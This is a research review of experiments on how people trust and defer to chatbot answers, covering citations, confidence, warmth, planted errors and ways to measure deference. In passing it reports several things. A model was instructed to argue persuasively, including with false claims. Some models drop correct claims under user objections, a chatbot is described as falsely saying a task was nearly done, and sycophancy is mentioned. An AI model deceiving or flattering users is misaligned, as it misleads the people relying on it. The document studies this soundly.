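Participants paid some attention to the content, but they usually agreed even when an explanation contradicted its own answer. This happened in three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers. For example, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with 69.7% of the self-contradictory responses, compared with 83.3% of the responses whose explanations were consistent. The comparison is observational,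 because the contradictions arose by accident and those three questions may have differed in other ways.

People also respond to how confident a source sounds. Lack and colleagues cite research showing that people rely on a witness's confidence even when the testimony contains contradictions. Expressions of doubt seem to have the opposite effect. *Personalized to Persuade* describes an experiment on AI search in which doubt expressed in the first person lowered both trust and agreement with the answers.

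Li and Aral tested another way to show confidence, by colouring phrases by how certain the model supposedly was. Some people saw low-confidence phrases in orange, and others also saw high-confidence phrases in green. Both versions lowered trust, though the one with green lowered it less. Li and Aral conclude that showing confidence reduces trust whether it is high or low, but nobody saw green alone, so the orange phrases could account for the whole effect. Any highlighting may also remind readers that the answer could be wrong. Plain black text gives no such reminder, even if the model is just as likely to be wrong.

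### Citations and appeals to research

In the same experiment, adding reference links increased people's trust in the AI's answers and their willingness to share them. Broken or invented links had as much effect as valid ones. Of the nine questions, only the three on AI and jobs, inflation, and civilian oversight of the police showed a significant effect on trust.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, let 303 people ask ChatGPT anything they liked and rate their trust in each answer. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the citations were links taken at random from other people's questions. Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without, and one citation raised trust as much as five. Ding and colleagues report that even random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones did.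 Li and Aral found no such difference, perhaps because an invented link can look relevant, whereas a link from an unrelated question looks out of place.

Links were more useful in Kim and colleagues' experiment, where they raised agreement with right answers and lowered agreement with wrong ones by ten points when there was no explanation. The studies are compatible because Li and Aral asked people how much they trusted an answer, while Kim and colleagues recorded which answer people chose. Kim and colleagues' links were also all real and mostly led to accurate pages.

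Links can make answers in general look more trustworthy while helping people who open them catch mistakes. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a link got the question right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but ignored them. Participants chose whether to open links, so some of those who did may have been more careful or already suspicious.

When a chatbot appeals to "research" without a link, the user has no source to open. Such appeals may be common, since Biswas and Lin found that chatbots often invoked outside authorities but rarely wrote out a web address. The three experiments tested links and citations, so they don't show whether an appeal to research without either raises trust as much.

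### Warmth and personalisation

If people trust sources that seem friendly and seem to know them, a warm, personalised chatbot should have more authority than a plain one. *Personalized to Persuade* tested this with 407 people in the United Kingdom. Participants read about a fictional city planning a flood barrier and about experts who recommended setting money aside for the project's risks. They decided whether to approve that budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked with an AI assistant that argued the experts had exaggerated the risks, after which they decided on the budget and rated the experts again.

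The experimenters randomly assigned each participant to one of four versions of the assistant, all of which used the same arguments. The assistant was either neutral or warm, and the warm versions praised the participant's questions and added emojis. It also either explained the arguments in general terms or contextualised them with analogies from the participant's work, studies or hobbies.

Neither warmth nor contextualisation had a significant effect on participants' ratings of their emotional trust or their trust in the assistant's competence.

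There was no detectable effect on reliance either. In every group, 54% to 60% of those who first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation. Across all groups, only 9.5% of those who first rejected it later approved it.

The plain assistant reduced confidence in the experts the most. Adding only warmth or only contextualisation made the reduction about seven points smaller, but adding both left the reduction about the same as with the plain assistant.

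This evidence is experimental, but it comes from one conversation about an imaginary city in which no participant had a stake. Participants rated even the neutral assistants above the midpoint for warmth, so the emojis may have added little. The paper cites earlier studies in which personalised product recommendations increased trust, and others in which warmth made people more likely to accept AI answers when they were very uncertain. Other researchers have run longer trials of personalisation and of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

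The high rate of switching doesn't show that people defer to AI over experts. Everyone heard the counterarguments from an AI, so we don't know how many would have switched after reading the same points in a newspaper. Some participants may have found the arguments convincing, which would be persuasion rather than deference. People who rated the assistant as more competent were more likely to reject the budget, but they gave those ratings after deciding and may have been justifying their choice. Those who said they knew more about AI trusted its competence less but followed it more, so a survey of trust alone would have been misleading about whom the assistant influenced.

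### Asking is cheap and checking is not

Nora can ask a chatbot about her painkiller in ten seconds. To check the answer, she has to find the leaflet or wait for the pharmacist to pick up the phone. She may defer to the chatbot just because checking takes more effort, even if nothing about the answer impresses her.

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. Participants spent about 1.1 minutes on a question when they ignored the links and 2.1 minutes when they opened one. Ding and colleagues recorded even less checking, though participants only had to move the mouse over a citation to see its address. They did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or just under 10%, and tended to give those answers lower trust ratings. Li and Aral found that people who trusted AI results more spent less time on them. These findings are observational because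 none of the experimenters made checking harder for some participants than for others. People may have checked because they were already suspicious, or what they found may have lowered their trust.

People also check more when someone is watching. Kim and colleagues found that people opened sources about 64% of the time in the think-aloud sessions, but only 26% of the time in the online experiment. Everyday use is probably closer to the online experiment, although someone asking about their own medicine has more reason to be careful.

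As a chatbot improves, users have less to gain from checking it. Suppose Nora checks a chatbot's answers by calling her pharmacist, and each call takes ten minutes and always reveals whether the chatbot was wrong. If the chatbot is wrong once in ten answers, she will spend an average of 100 minutes on the phone for each error she finds. If it is wrong once in 50, she will spend more than eight hours. It can therefore be sensible to check less as a chatbot improves, provided that the remaining errors are no more harmful than the earlier ones. But Nora needs to know how accurate the chatbot is, and she may try to learn this from her own experience with it.

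### How trust grows with use

In an influential account, the researcher Bonnie Muir proposed that people's trust in an automated machine grows in stages as it performs well. Roughly, an operator first finds the machine predictable because it behaves as she expects, then comes to regard it as dependable, and finally has faith that it will cope with situations she hasn't seen. Failures reduce her trust. On this account, a user might begin by asking a chatbot for recipes, find that they work, and eventually trust it about medicines.

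Muir and Neville Moray tested the account on operators of a simulated plant in *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996). The operators' trust depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. Any sign of incompetence reduced it, even one that did not affect the plant's overall performance. This supports the idea that trust follows performance. But the results also suggested that the stages of trust occur in the opposite order to the one the account proposed, with faith first and predictability last, as *Revisiting Trust in Machines* explains. With a few exceptions, trust changed very little with experience.

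In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) dispute the stage account for chatbots. In 2025 they studied 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore, nearly all of them daily chatbot users. The participants recorded their experiences in video diaries, and researchers interviewed them at home or at work for about two hours. Many had been enthusiastic from the start, and serious errors did little to reduce their use.

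Rhonda, a business owner, asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using the chatbot because she felt it had helped her in more important ways, including recognising signs of spiritual abuse and leaving a religious cult. Beacock and colleagues think that users like her weigh the harm from errors against gains in agency, their sense of being able to shape their own lives. Teddy, a salesman, said that using AI was worth the risk if errors were rare and wouldn't do much damage.

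This ethnography shows how people explain their own behaviour, which experiments rarely do. But because Beacock and colleagues recruited daily users, they would have missed anyone who had stopped using chatbots after a bad error. Google, which sells a chatbot, funded the research and employed several of the researchers.

Their findings are also about continued use, which is different from believing particular answers. Sal, a medical student, found that a chatbot had invented an important figure in its investment advice, but he kept using it, explaining, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place." His case counts against the idea that people use only what they trust, but it doesn't explain how trust grows in those who have it. Lila, who struggled with self-doubt, came much closer to treating a chatbot as an authority. She kept sending her work emails back to ChatGPT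 for revision because she believed that whatever it produced was better than her own writing. Beacock and colleagues found that participants with little confidence in their own judgement were often more deferential.

### Errors that users don't notice

An error can reduce trust only if the user notices it. Suppose a chatbot gives Nora 100 answers about medicines and 85 of them are right. If she notices one error in five, she will spot three of the 15 wrong answers and believe the other 12. She will then think the chatbot is right 97% of the time.

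If a chatbot's accuracy is a and a user notices a share d of its errors, its apparent accuracy to her is 1 − d(1 − a), assuming she never mistakes a right answer for a wrong one. Suppose it is right about cooking 97% of the time and she notices every error, because the dish fails. Suppose its accuracy on medicines is 85% and she notices a fifth of the errors. It will seem 97% accurate on both subjects, and she cannot tell from her own experience that it is wrong about medicines five times as often.

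A chatbot can also seem to improve without becoming more accurate. If its errors about medicines became more plausible and Nora noticed only one in 15 of them, it would seem to her to be right 99% of the time. A German lawyer in Beacock and colleagues' study complained that chatbots present wrong results so believably that it is hard to tell whether they are correct.

Trust may make errors harder to notice. In *Critical or Compliant?*, people who agreed with the model and trusted it more detected fewer flaws in its reasoning. This doesn't show that trust causes people to miss errors, because they could equally well trust the model because they missed its errors. If Nora's good impression led her to notice only one error in ten, the chatbot would seem right 98.5% of the time, which could make her even less watchful.

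Nora could correct her impression if she knew what share of errors she notices. If she knew it was one fifth, she could infer from the three errors she spotted in 100 answers that there were 15. She can't learn that share just by using the chatbot, but she can check some of the answers she had accepted. If she picked 20 of them at random and took them to a pharmacist, she could expect to find two or three errors.

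### What happens when a user objects

Users can also test an answer by disputing it. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, studied how 14 language models respond. They put questions to each model and followed its answer with a scripted objection. There were six types of objection:

- The claim is false.
- It lacks evidence.
- The model isn't competent on the subject.
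- The answer conflicts with established knowledge.
- The model has no right to give advice.
- The advice could cause harm.

Another language model classified 32,340 replies by what happened to the original claim, whose authority the reply relied on, how it treated the user, and what support it offered. These categories were kept separate because a reply can give way in tone without giving way in substance. While 85% of the replies validated the user, for example by apologising or granting that the user had a point, 65% of all replies kept the original claim. Another 18% softened the claim, 15% dropped it and 1.5% replaced it with a different one. A third of the replies contained an explicit apology, and 59% of those kept the claim.

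GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in 0.8% of replies, while a small, older DeepSeek model did so in 40%. Newer models may behave differently. About 96% of the first answers to factual questions were right, so keeping them was usually correct.

The study had no human users, so it doesn't show how these replies affect trust. We can still work out what a user should learn from them. Suppose a chatbot's first answers are right 90% of the time, and when Nora objects, it keeps 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it will keep 72 right ones and four wrong ones, so an answer it keeps is about 95% likely to be right. It will abandon 18 right answers and six wrong ones, so even the answers it abandons were right three times out of four. If it kept right and wrong answers at the same rate, Nora couldn't learn anything from its response about whether its first answer was right.

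When a chatbot gives in to a user's objection, some users will decide they can't rely on it. Participants in Kim and colleagues' think-aloud study took inconsistent answers as a sign of unreliability. But if Nora objects because she holds a false belief, a chatbot that gives in will seem to confirm that belief. She may then trust the chatbot more, since people in *Critical or Compliant?* trusted a model mainly when they agreed with its conclusion.

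Standing firm when a user objects could also affect a chatbot's authority, whether the chatbot is right or wrong. A user who later finds that it was right has good reason to give its answers more weight. If it was wrong, a firm and polite reply may still convince her that the mistake was hers. If the chatbot apologises but repeats its claim, she may also mistake the apology for a correction and accept the claim.

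In disputes over health advice, 57% of the replies referred the user to an outside authority, often a doctor, compared with 6% in disputes over facts on any subject. A referral could reduce the chatbot's authority by suggesting that someone else is better placed to answer, but it could also increase trust in everything else the chatbot produces by making it seem responsible. For example, if Nora objects to the answer about her painkiller and the chatbot tells her to ask a pharmacist, she may call one, or she may decide that such a careful adviser was probably right the first time and take the tablet.

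## Measuring deference in experiments

Most people in Kim and colleagues' experiment agreed with the AI's wrong answers, but many of them would have chosen those answers on their own. To measure deference, researchers need to know what people would have thought without the AI. The most direct method is to have people answer a question, show them the AI's advice, and let them answer again. Psychologists developed this method to study advice from other people.

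### How far an estimate moves

When the answer is a number, researchers usually calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose Nora guesses that a bowl of soup has 100 calories, a chatbot estimates 160, and she settles on 145. She has moved 45 of the 60 calories between her guess and the advice, so the weight she gave the advice is 0.75. The weight would be 0 if she had ignored the advice and 1 if she had adopted it completely.

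The weight also indicates how good she thinks the advice is. Suppose she weights each estimate by its precision, meaning how closely such estimates tend to cluster around the truth. Then, by a formula in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), a weight of w on the advice implies that she treats it as w / (1 − w) times as precise as her own guess. For example, a weight of 0.75 implies that she treats it as three times as precise. Under preemption, her own guess would not count, so the weight would be 1 and the ratio infinite.

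If Nora and her adviser were equally precise and made independent errors, she should move halfway towards the adviser's estimate, but people usually move less. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. They moved 32% of the way when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. On average they moved 39% of the way, according to *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025), so they treated advice as about two thirds as precise as their own estimates.

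An average weight can be misleading, because 0.5 could mean that everyone moved halfway to the advice or that half the people adopted it and the rest ignored it. *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, by Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, analyses such differences across experiments. The measure is also unstable when the advice is close to the first estimate. If Nora had first guessed 158 and ended at 161, her weight would be 1.5, although she moved by only three calories. The weight also doesn't show whether she was wise to move, because it is the same whether the soup has 160 calories or 90.

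### Whether a choice changes

Most chatbot experiments use questions with only a few possible answers. Suppose Nora answers 100 yes-or-no questions about medicines, sees a chatbot's answer to each, and answers again. At first she is right on 60, while the chatbot is right on 80. They are both right on 50 and both wrong on 10. They disagree on the other 40, where the chatbot is right on 30 and Nora on 10. She switches to the chatbot's answer on 18 of the 30 and 4 of the 10. She never changes an answer when they agree.

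| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Switch rate: how often she adopts the chatbot's answer when they disagree | 22 of 40 | 55% |
| Follow rate on right answers | 68 of 80 | 85% |
| Follow rate on wrong answers | 14 of 20 | 70% |
| How often she moves to right advice after being wrong | 18 of 30 | 60% |
| How often she resists wrong advice after being right | 6 of 10 | 60% |

Nora follows 14 of the chatbot's wrong answers, or 70%. But in 10 of those cases she had already given the same wrong answer herself, so the chatbot misled her only four times.

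The switch rate leaves out these cases of agreement, but it doesn't distinguish good switches from bad ones. Some switches may also have nothing to do with the advice, because people who are guessing often change their minds. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) corrects for these chance switches. It assumes that someone with confidence c, from 0 for a pure guess to 1 for certainty, would switch by chance (1 − c) / 2 of the time. In the first experiment, 123 students discussed questions with a model instructed to argue for an assigned answer. On the last question, where students had little confidence in their initial answers, the chance rate averaged 40%, but they switched 79% of the time.

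The last two rows of the table come from Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. They call the first measure relative AI reliance and the second relative self-reliance:

relative AI reliance = times the person moved from a wrong answer to right advice / times the person was wrong at first and the advice was right

relative self-reliance = times the person kept a right answer against wrong advice / times the person was right at first and the advice was wrong

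They leave out cases of agreement because nobody can tell from the final answer whether the person relied on the AI or on herself.

The two measures are most informative together. Someone who switched in a fixed share s of disagreements, regardless of who was right, would score s on the first measure and 1 − s on the second, for a total of 1. Nora's scores add up to 1.2, so she has some ability to tell good advice from bad.

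Schemmer and colleagues had 199 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with AI advice that was wrong half the time. In the relevant cases, people switched to right advice 29.6% of the time and to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, so they mostly kept their own answers whether the AI was right or wrong. Schemmer and colleagues took the 71.9% of cases in which people resisted wrong advice as a sign that they could recognise it, but people resisted right advice almost as often. A second group, who also saw which words had influenced the AI's verdict, switched to right advice 38.9% of the time and to wrong advice 30.6% of the time, so they distinguished right advice from wrong slightly better.

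Neither measure shows whether a person should defer more. Nora gets 74 answers right, up from 60 on her own, but she would have gotten 80 right by always following the chatbot. According to *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), one common definition of appropriate reliance is agreeing with the AI when it is right and disagreeing when it is wrong. By that standard, following a wrong answer is always inappropriate, even if nobody could have spotted the error. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) instead compares people's results with the best that anyone could achieve by combining the information in their own predictions and the AI's.

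Recording a first answer can also reduce the deference being measured. Nora usually asks a chatbot before she has worked out her own answer. If an experimenter makes her commit to one first, she may think harder about the question or become reluctant to back down. Researchers who skip the first answer avoid this problem, but then they can't tell deference from agreement in any single case.

### Following an answer without believing it

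Nora might enter a chatbot's answer in a quiz without believing it. If she has no idea what the answer is and loses nothing by being wrong, she may as well use the chatbot's suggestion. She then relies on the chatbot without deferring to it, because she hasn't accepted its claim.

Experimenters can make this less likely by letting people decline to answer and charging them for mistakes. Suppose a right answer earns g, a wrong one costs l, and declining earns nothing. Someone who only wants to maximise her winnings should answer if she thinks her chance of being right is above l / (g + l). If g is ten cents, raising l from ten cents to 90 cents raises the threshold from 50% to 90%, which makes an answer much better evidence of belief.

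Researchers can also ask people how confident they are. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, average confidence on the last question rose from 21% before the conversation to 76% after it, which suggests that many students believed their new answers. A researcher could test whether a belief lasts by repeating the question a week later without the AI, and whether it depends on the source by revealing that the AI was unreliable and seeing who changes their answer.

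Asking people how much they rely on an AI system is a poor substitute for observing what they do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between people's reported reliance and how often they followed the AI's recommendations, so reported reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they did so.

### The same answer from another source

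Suppose 70% of people adopt a chatbot's wrong answer about a painkiller. They may be deferring to AI in particular, or they may accept any plausible answer they are given. To distinguish these explanations, researchers should show other people the same words attributed to a pharmacist or a web page. They also need a group that receives no advice, to learn how many people would give that wrong answer anyway.

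For example, 30% of participants might give the wrong answer with no advice, 62% after reading that answer on a web page, 65% after reading it from a pharmacist and 70% after reading it from a chatbot. The chatbot's advice would then have raised the share of wrong answers by 40 percentage points, but only five to eight of those points would be due to people thinking that it came from AI rather than from a pharmacist or a web page.

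Researchers have used this kind of control for financial advice. In *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), participants read advice in the style of an AI system, an expert or an online community, with the correct source label, a wrong one or none. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) found that people rated the quality of AI-style advice about half a standard deviation higher when it was labelled as an expert's than when it had no label. Changing the label on expert-style advice made comparatively little difference. People may follow advice they rate poorly, so these ratings do not directly measure deference.

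An experiment can compare AI advisers with human ones without isolating the effect of the source. In Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, participants discussed questions with either OpenAI's GPT-5 or another participant. They agreed with the model after 83% of conversations and with the person after 65%. But the researchers called both "an advisor", and the model's messages were about four times as long. The comparison therefore shows that the model argued more persuasively, but it doesn't show that people give more credit to an argument because it comes from AI. About half of those who talked to a person thought they were talking to an AI system, and they switched about as often as those who thought their adviser was human.

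*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) likewise concludes from earlier research that people's use of advice doesn't depend on whether the adviser is a human or an AI. Li and Aral found that labelling search results as AI-generated slightly lowered trust. If these findings hold generally, people may adopt a chatbot's wrong answers mainly because they are available and plausible. That would still matter, because chatbots supply such answers on almost any subject.

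### Planted errors in reasoning puzzles

The best-known experiments on how people respond to a chatbot's errors are in Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026). The experiments used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

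In Study 1, 359 people each tried seven puzzles. One group of 121 worked alone, and the other 238 people could consult a version of ChatGPT on the same screen. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. Shaw and Nave chose at random which puzzles it would get wrong.

People who worked alone answered 45.8% of the puzzles correctly. Those with access to the AI answered 71.0% correctly when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on slightly more than half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

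The 79.8% applies only to the 52.8% of wrong-answer trials on which people chose to consult the AI, so they consulted it and adopted its error on about 42% of all wrong-answer trials. People who trusted AI more also consulted it more, and people may have asked for help mainly with puzzles they found difficult, so we can't assume that they would have followed the AI as often on the puzzles they solved without it.

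Shaw and Nave also didn't record a first answer. Because the planted error was always the tempting answer, some people who "followed" the AI would have made the same mistake alone. Comparing the randomly assigned groups gives a better estimate of the AI's effect. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell 14.3 percentage points, from 45.8% to 31.5%. If the AI affected only people who consulted it, the whole fall came from the 52.8% of trials on which they did so, and accuracy on those trials fell by about 27 points (14.3 / 0.528). So when people consulted the AI and it was wrong, they adopted its answer about 80 times in 100, but they would have answered correctly without it in only about 27 of those 80 cases.

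Shaw and Nave interpret their results as "cognitive surrender", in which a person adopts the AI's output with minimal scrutiny, without constructing her own answer. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which she delegates part of a task but keeps thinking about it. Across the three studies, people who consulted the AI when it was wrong followed it 73.2% of the time, which Shaw and Nave counted as surrender. Another 19.7% of the time, people rejected the error and answered correctly, which counted as offloading.

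But they define surrender by how a person thinks and measure it by her answers. Their measure would count someone who studied the AI's explanation for five minutes and found it convincing, but not someone who accepted a right answer without reading the explanation. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, find this gap throughout the research they review. Nearly every study measured whether people relied on wrong information, but few directly measured whether people doubted or tried to check it.

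Shaw and Nave found that people with access to the AI were more confident on average than those without it (77.0% compared with 65.3%), although the AI was wrong about half the time. Their confidence didn't fall significantly as the number of wrong answers rose. This suggests that many people believed the answers they entered.

### Incentives and feedback

People might be more careful if they were paid for correct answers. In Study 3, Shaw and Nave gave some of their 450 participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and told them immediately after each puzzle whether they were right. The others got neither the rewards nor the feedback.

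People who consulted the AI followed its wrong answers less often (57.7% of the time, down from 80.0%) and its right answers more often (92.2%, up from 87.6%). So they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious of the AI.

However, incentives with feedback also made participants better at the puzzles, raising accuracy without the AI from 42.4% to 64.2%. When the AI was available but wrong, accuracy rose from 30.7% to 45.5%. Wrong advice was therefore associated with a loss of about 12 points in the ordinary condition and about 19 points with incentives and feedback. The difference between these losses could be due to chance, since each person had only one puzzle without the AI, but there is no sign that wrong advice did less harm with incentives and feedback. People may have rejected more errors mainly because they had solved more of the puzzles themselves.

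Participants received the incentives and the feedback together, so this experiment can't show which mattered. Jones and colleagues' third experiment varied feedback on its own. Each of 420 students got advice on four questions from an AI assistant that was either right on all four or wrong on all four. Some learned the correct answer after each question and others never did. For the fifth question, the experimenters chose one that the student had already answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average, and had the assistant support the wrong answer. About half the students discussed the questions with the assistant, while the rest saw only a bare message from it saying that a particular answer was correct.

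| How often students gave up their correct answer | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, assistant had been right | 67% | 38% |
| Conversation, assistant had been wrong | 21% | 48% |
| Bare message, assistant had been right | 25% | 19% |
| Bare message, assistant had been wrong | 6% | 16% |

Without feedback, students were no less likely to follow an assistant that had been wrong four times than one that had always been right (48% versus 38%, a difference that could be due to chance). With feedback, they mostly stopped following the unreliable assistant. But they also became more willing to follow the reliable one, and 67% gave up a correct answer when it made its first mistake. Feedback can therefore make people more likely to accept the rare errors of a source that is usually right.

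The bare messages also help to separate deference from persuasion. A student who changed her answer after a bare message had been given no argument for the new answer, so if she believed it, she was deferring. Students switched after 17% of these messages and 42% of the conversations, so much of the assistant's influence came from what it said to support its answers. Some students may have understood and accepted its arguments, while others may have deferred to it on the arguments as well. These figures probably overstate an ordinary chatbot's influence, because Jones and colleagues instructed the model to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to make false claims.

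### Giving up "I don't know"

Most experiments either don't let people decline to answer when they don't know, or don't count how often they do. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, counted how often people declined in five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that people seldom write about online, and a language model that got nearly all the questions wrong.

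In Study 1a, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could consult the AI. The AI had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so in Study 1b the researchers used answers saved from the first study. The share of "I don't know" responses was 44% without AI and 3% with it.

Study 2 also measured confidence. Without money at stake, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 for people without AI and 75.9 for those who could consult it. Some of the difference may come from people who declined to answer and reported low confidence, but they gave only 17% of the responses in the group without AI. Even if they had all reported zero, the other responses in that group would have averaged only about 36. So people with access to AI weren't just entering its suggestions to fill in the box.

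Access to the AI also made people less accurate. In the experiments that scored accuracy, with no money at stake, people without AI got 27.5% of the questions right, while those with AI got 9.2% right. Since the AI group answered more questions but got fewer right, some people must have followed the AI on questions they could have answered correctly themselves.

In Studies 2 to 4, some participants earned ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one. In Study 3, a reminder of these payments appeared with every question.

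| Study 3 | No money at stake | Money at stake |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know", without AI | 32% | 41% |
| "I don't know", with AI | 2% | 8% |
| Correct, without AI | 28% | 27% |
| Correct, with AI | 11% | 16% |

People were a little more willing to decline to answer when money was at stake, and those with access to the AI consulted it on 4.5 questions on average instead of 5.3. But people still answered far too often. At these rates, a person with AI would lose about 36 cents over six questions, and a person without it would lose about three cents.

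In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as AI summaries often do in search results. Without stakes, people who saw the AI's answer responded "I don't know" 1% of the time, compared with 35% among people who saw no AI answer. With stakes, the figures were 7% and 39%. Because nobody chose whether to see the advice, the effect can't be due only to the kind of person who asks for help, or to people asking only when they are stuck.

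The advice was usually wrong, but participants didn't know that, so their readiness to answer could still have been sensible delegation to a tool they expected to be reliable, contrary to what Marcoccia and colleagues argue. Nora may have good reason to expect a chatbot to know the colour of a football kit, and the experimenters gave her no feedback that would have changed her mind. If a friend who had just seen the film had told her the colour, she would also have stopped answering "I don't know", and that wouldn't seem strange. To show that AI has a special effect on people's willingness to suspend judgement, the researchers would have needed to attribute the same answers to a friend or a film website for comparison.

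The results do show that people didn't become cautious on their own, even on questions where a chatbot might plausibly lack the information. Someone who knows that language models are trained mostly on text might have doubted a chatbot's answer about the colour of a cartoon turtle. Most participants either didn't think of this or didn't act on it.

### From these tasks to ordinary use

The AI was wrong about half the time in Shaw and Nave's experiments and almost always in Marcoccia and colleagues'. Researchers plant this many errors because they would otherwise need very large samples. If an AI made one mistake in 50 answers, 300 people answering six questions each would see only about 36 mistakes between them.

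How often people end up with false beliefs in everyday life depends partly on how often the AI is wrong, so we can't infer it from the follow rate in such an experiment alone. If people follow 80% of wrong answers and 5% of answers are wrong, they will adopt four wrong answers in every 100, but they may gain more from the other 95. We can estimate this balance from Shaw and Nave's Study 1. If the AI is wrong on a share e of the puzzles and people respond as they did in the experiment, they will answer 71.0 − 39.5e percent correctly. This is more than the 45.8% they get right alone as long as e is below about 64%. If the AI were wrong 5% of the time, they would answer 69% correctly. Although the experiment is known as evidence of surrender, it also suggests that even a rather bad chatbot would help people with these puzzles.

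The follow rate may also differ when errors are rare. People who keep seeing mistakes have more reason to be careful, so the experiments may underestimate how readily users accept an occasional error. The students who had received four right answers with feedback were more like someone who uses a good chatbot every day, and two thirds of them gave up a correct answer.

Other features of these experiments probably exaggerate deference. Participants had little to lose, and they were paid to answer questions that many of them would never have asked, such as one about a film character's pet. Shaw and Nave told online participants not to use outside help, so they couldn't check answers as they otherwise might. Shaw and Nave's puzzles are also designed to have a tempting wrong answer, which may make an AI's error seem more plausible than usual.

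Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, used tasks closer to everyday ones. They planted false information in the answers a chatbot gave 77 people as they solved a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip. Participants could also use a search engine. The researchers recorded clicks, typing, copying and pasting, then checked how much of the false information appeared in the final work.

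People who caught more errors tended to read the task carefully at the start and edit the text they pasted, while those who caught fewer tended to copy whole sections and return to the chatbot repeatedly. Some participants hesitated over a false claim and asked a follow-up question but then accepted it, so an observer who looked only for visible scrutiny might have thought they were being careful. Liu and colleagues told participants to use the chatbot and set time limits that made it hard to finish without it, so their experiment can't show how much people would choose to rely on it. The behaviour patterns are also correlations. Copying whole sections may lead people to miss errors, or people may copy whole sections because they see nothing wrong.

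High error rates and low stakes are less of a problem when researchers compare conditions within an experiment. If feedback helps people reject wrong answers about physics puzzles, it may also help them reject wrong answers about medicines. If 80% of participants follow a wrong answer about a puzzle, we should be much less confident that 80% of users would follow one about a medicine.

### When members of the public ask about medical problems

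In a randomised study by Bean and colleagues, members of the public read descriptions of medical situations and had to identify the condition and decide what to do about it. Some could consult a language model, while others used whatever resources they would ordinarily turn to. The study used ten situations and planted no errors, so any errors came from the models themselves.

Blanchard and colleagues report that people with access to a model identified relevant conditions and chose an appropriate course of action less often than the models did alone. They also did no better than people using their ordinary resources. If the models had given people the same answers they gave when tested alone, and people had simply adopted them, people should have done about as well as the models, so at least one of these assumptions is false.

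Perhaps people didn't follow good advice, which would be underreliance. But they may also have followed advice that was worse than the models' own scores would suggest. A model working alone can receive the whole description at once, whereas a person may leave out an important detail. If Nora tells a chatbot about her sore back but not the numbness in her leg, it may give advice that is sensible for a sore back but wrong for her condition. She could defer to it completely and still do worse than the model would have done if given both symptoms.

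The overall scores can't distinguish these explanations. Researchers would need to know, for each conversation, what the person thought at first, what she told the model, what it advised and what she finally decided. They could then calculate Schemmer and colleagues' two measures for the advice she actually received, and count separately the cases in which the model gave wrong advice because it lacked information that she had.

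## What it would take to show that deference is growing

Most experiments on AI advice take place in a single session, and de Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, points out that short-term results leave long-term claims unsupported. Repeating an experiment a year later and finding that users follow more of a chatbot's answers would not be enough to show that people have become more deferential. For example, the share of answers followed could rise from 84.5% to 91.5% without anyone changing how they treat an answer.

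### How an average can rise when nobody changes

Suppose users always adopt 95% of a chatbot's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. If the chatbot is right 70% of the time, they adopt 84.5% of its answers (0.70 × 95 + 0.30 × 60). If a new version is right 90% of the time, they adopt 91.5% (0.90 × 95 + 0.10 × 60), even though nobody has become more trusting or less careful. Users are better off with the new version, because they adopt 6 wrong answers in every 100 answers instead of 18.

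Researchers can avoid this problem by counting only wrong answers, but the average adoption rate can still rise when nobody has changed. Suppose light users adopt 40% of wrong answers and heavy users adopt 80%. If heavy users go from 30% to 50% of the sample, the average rises from 52% to 60%. This composition effect can also hide a real decline in deference. If every light user had meanwhile fallen to 38% and every heavy user to 78%, the average would still have risen, to 58%.

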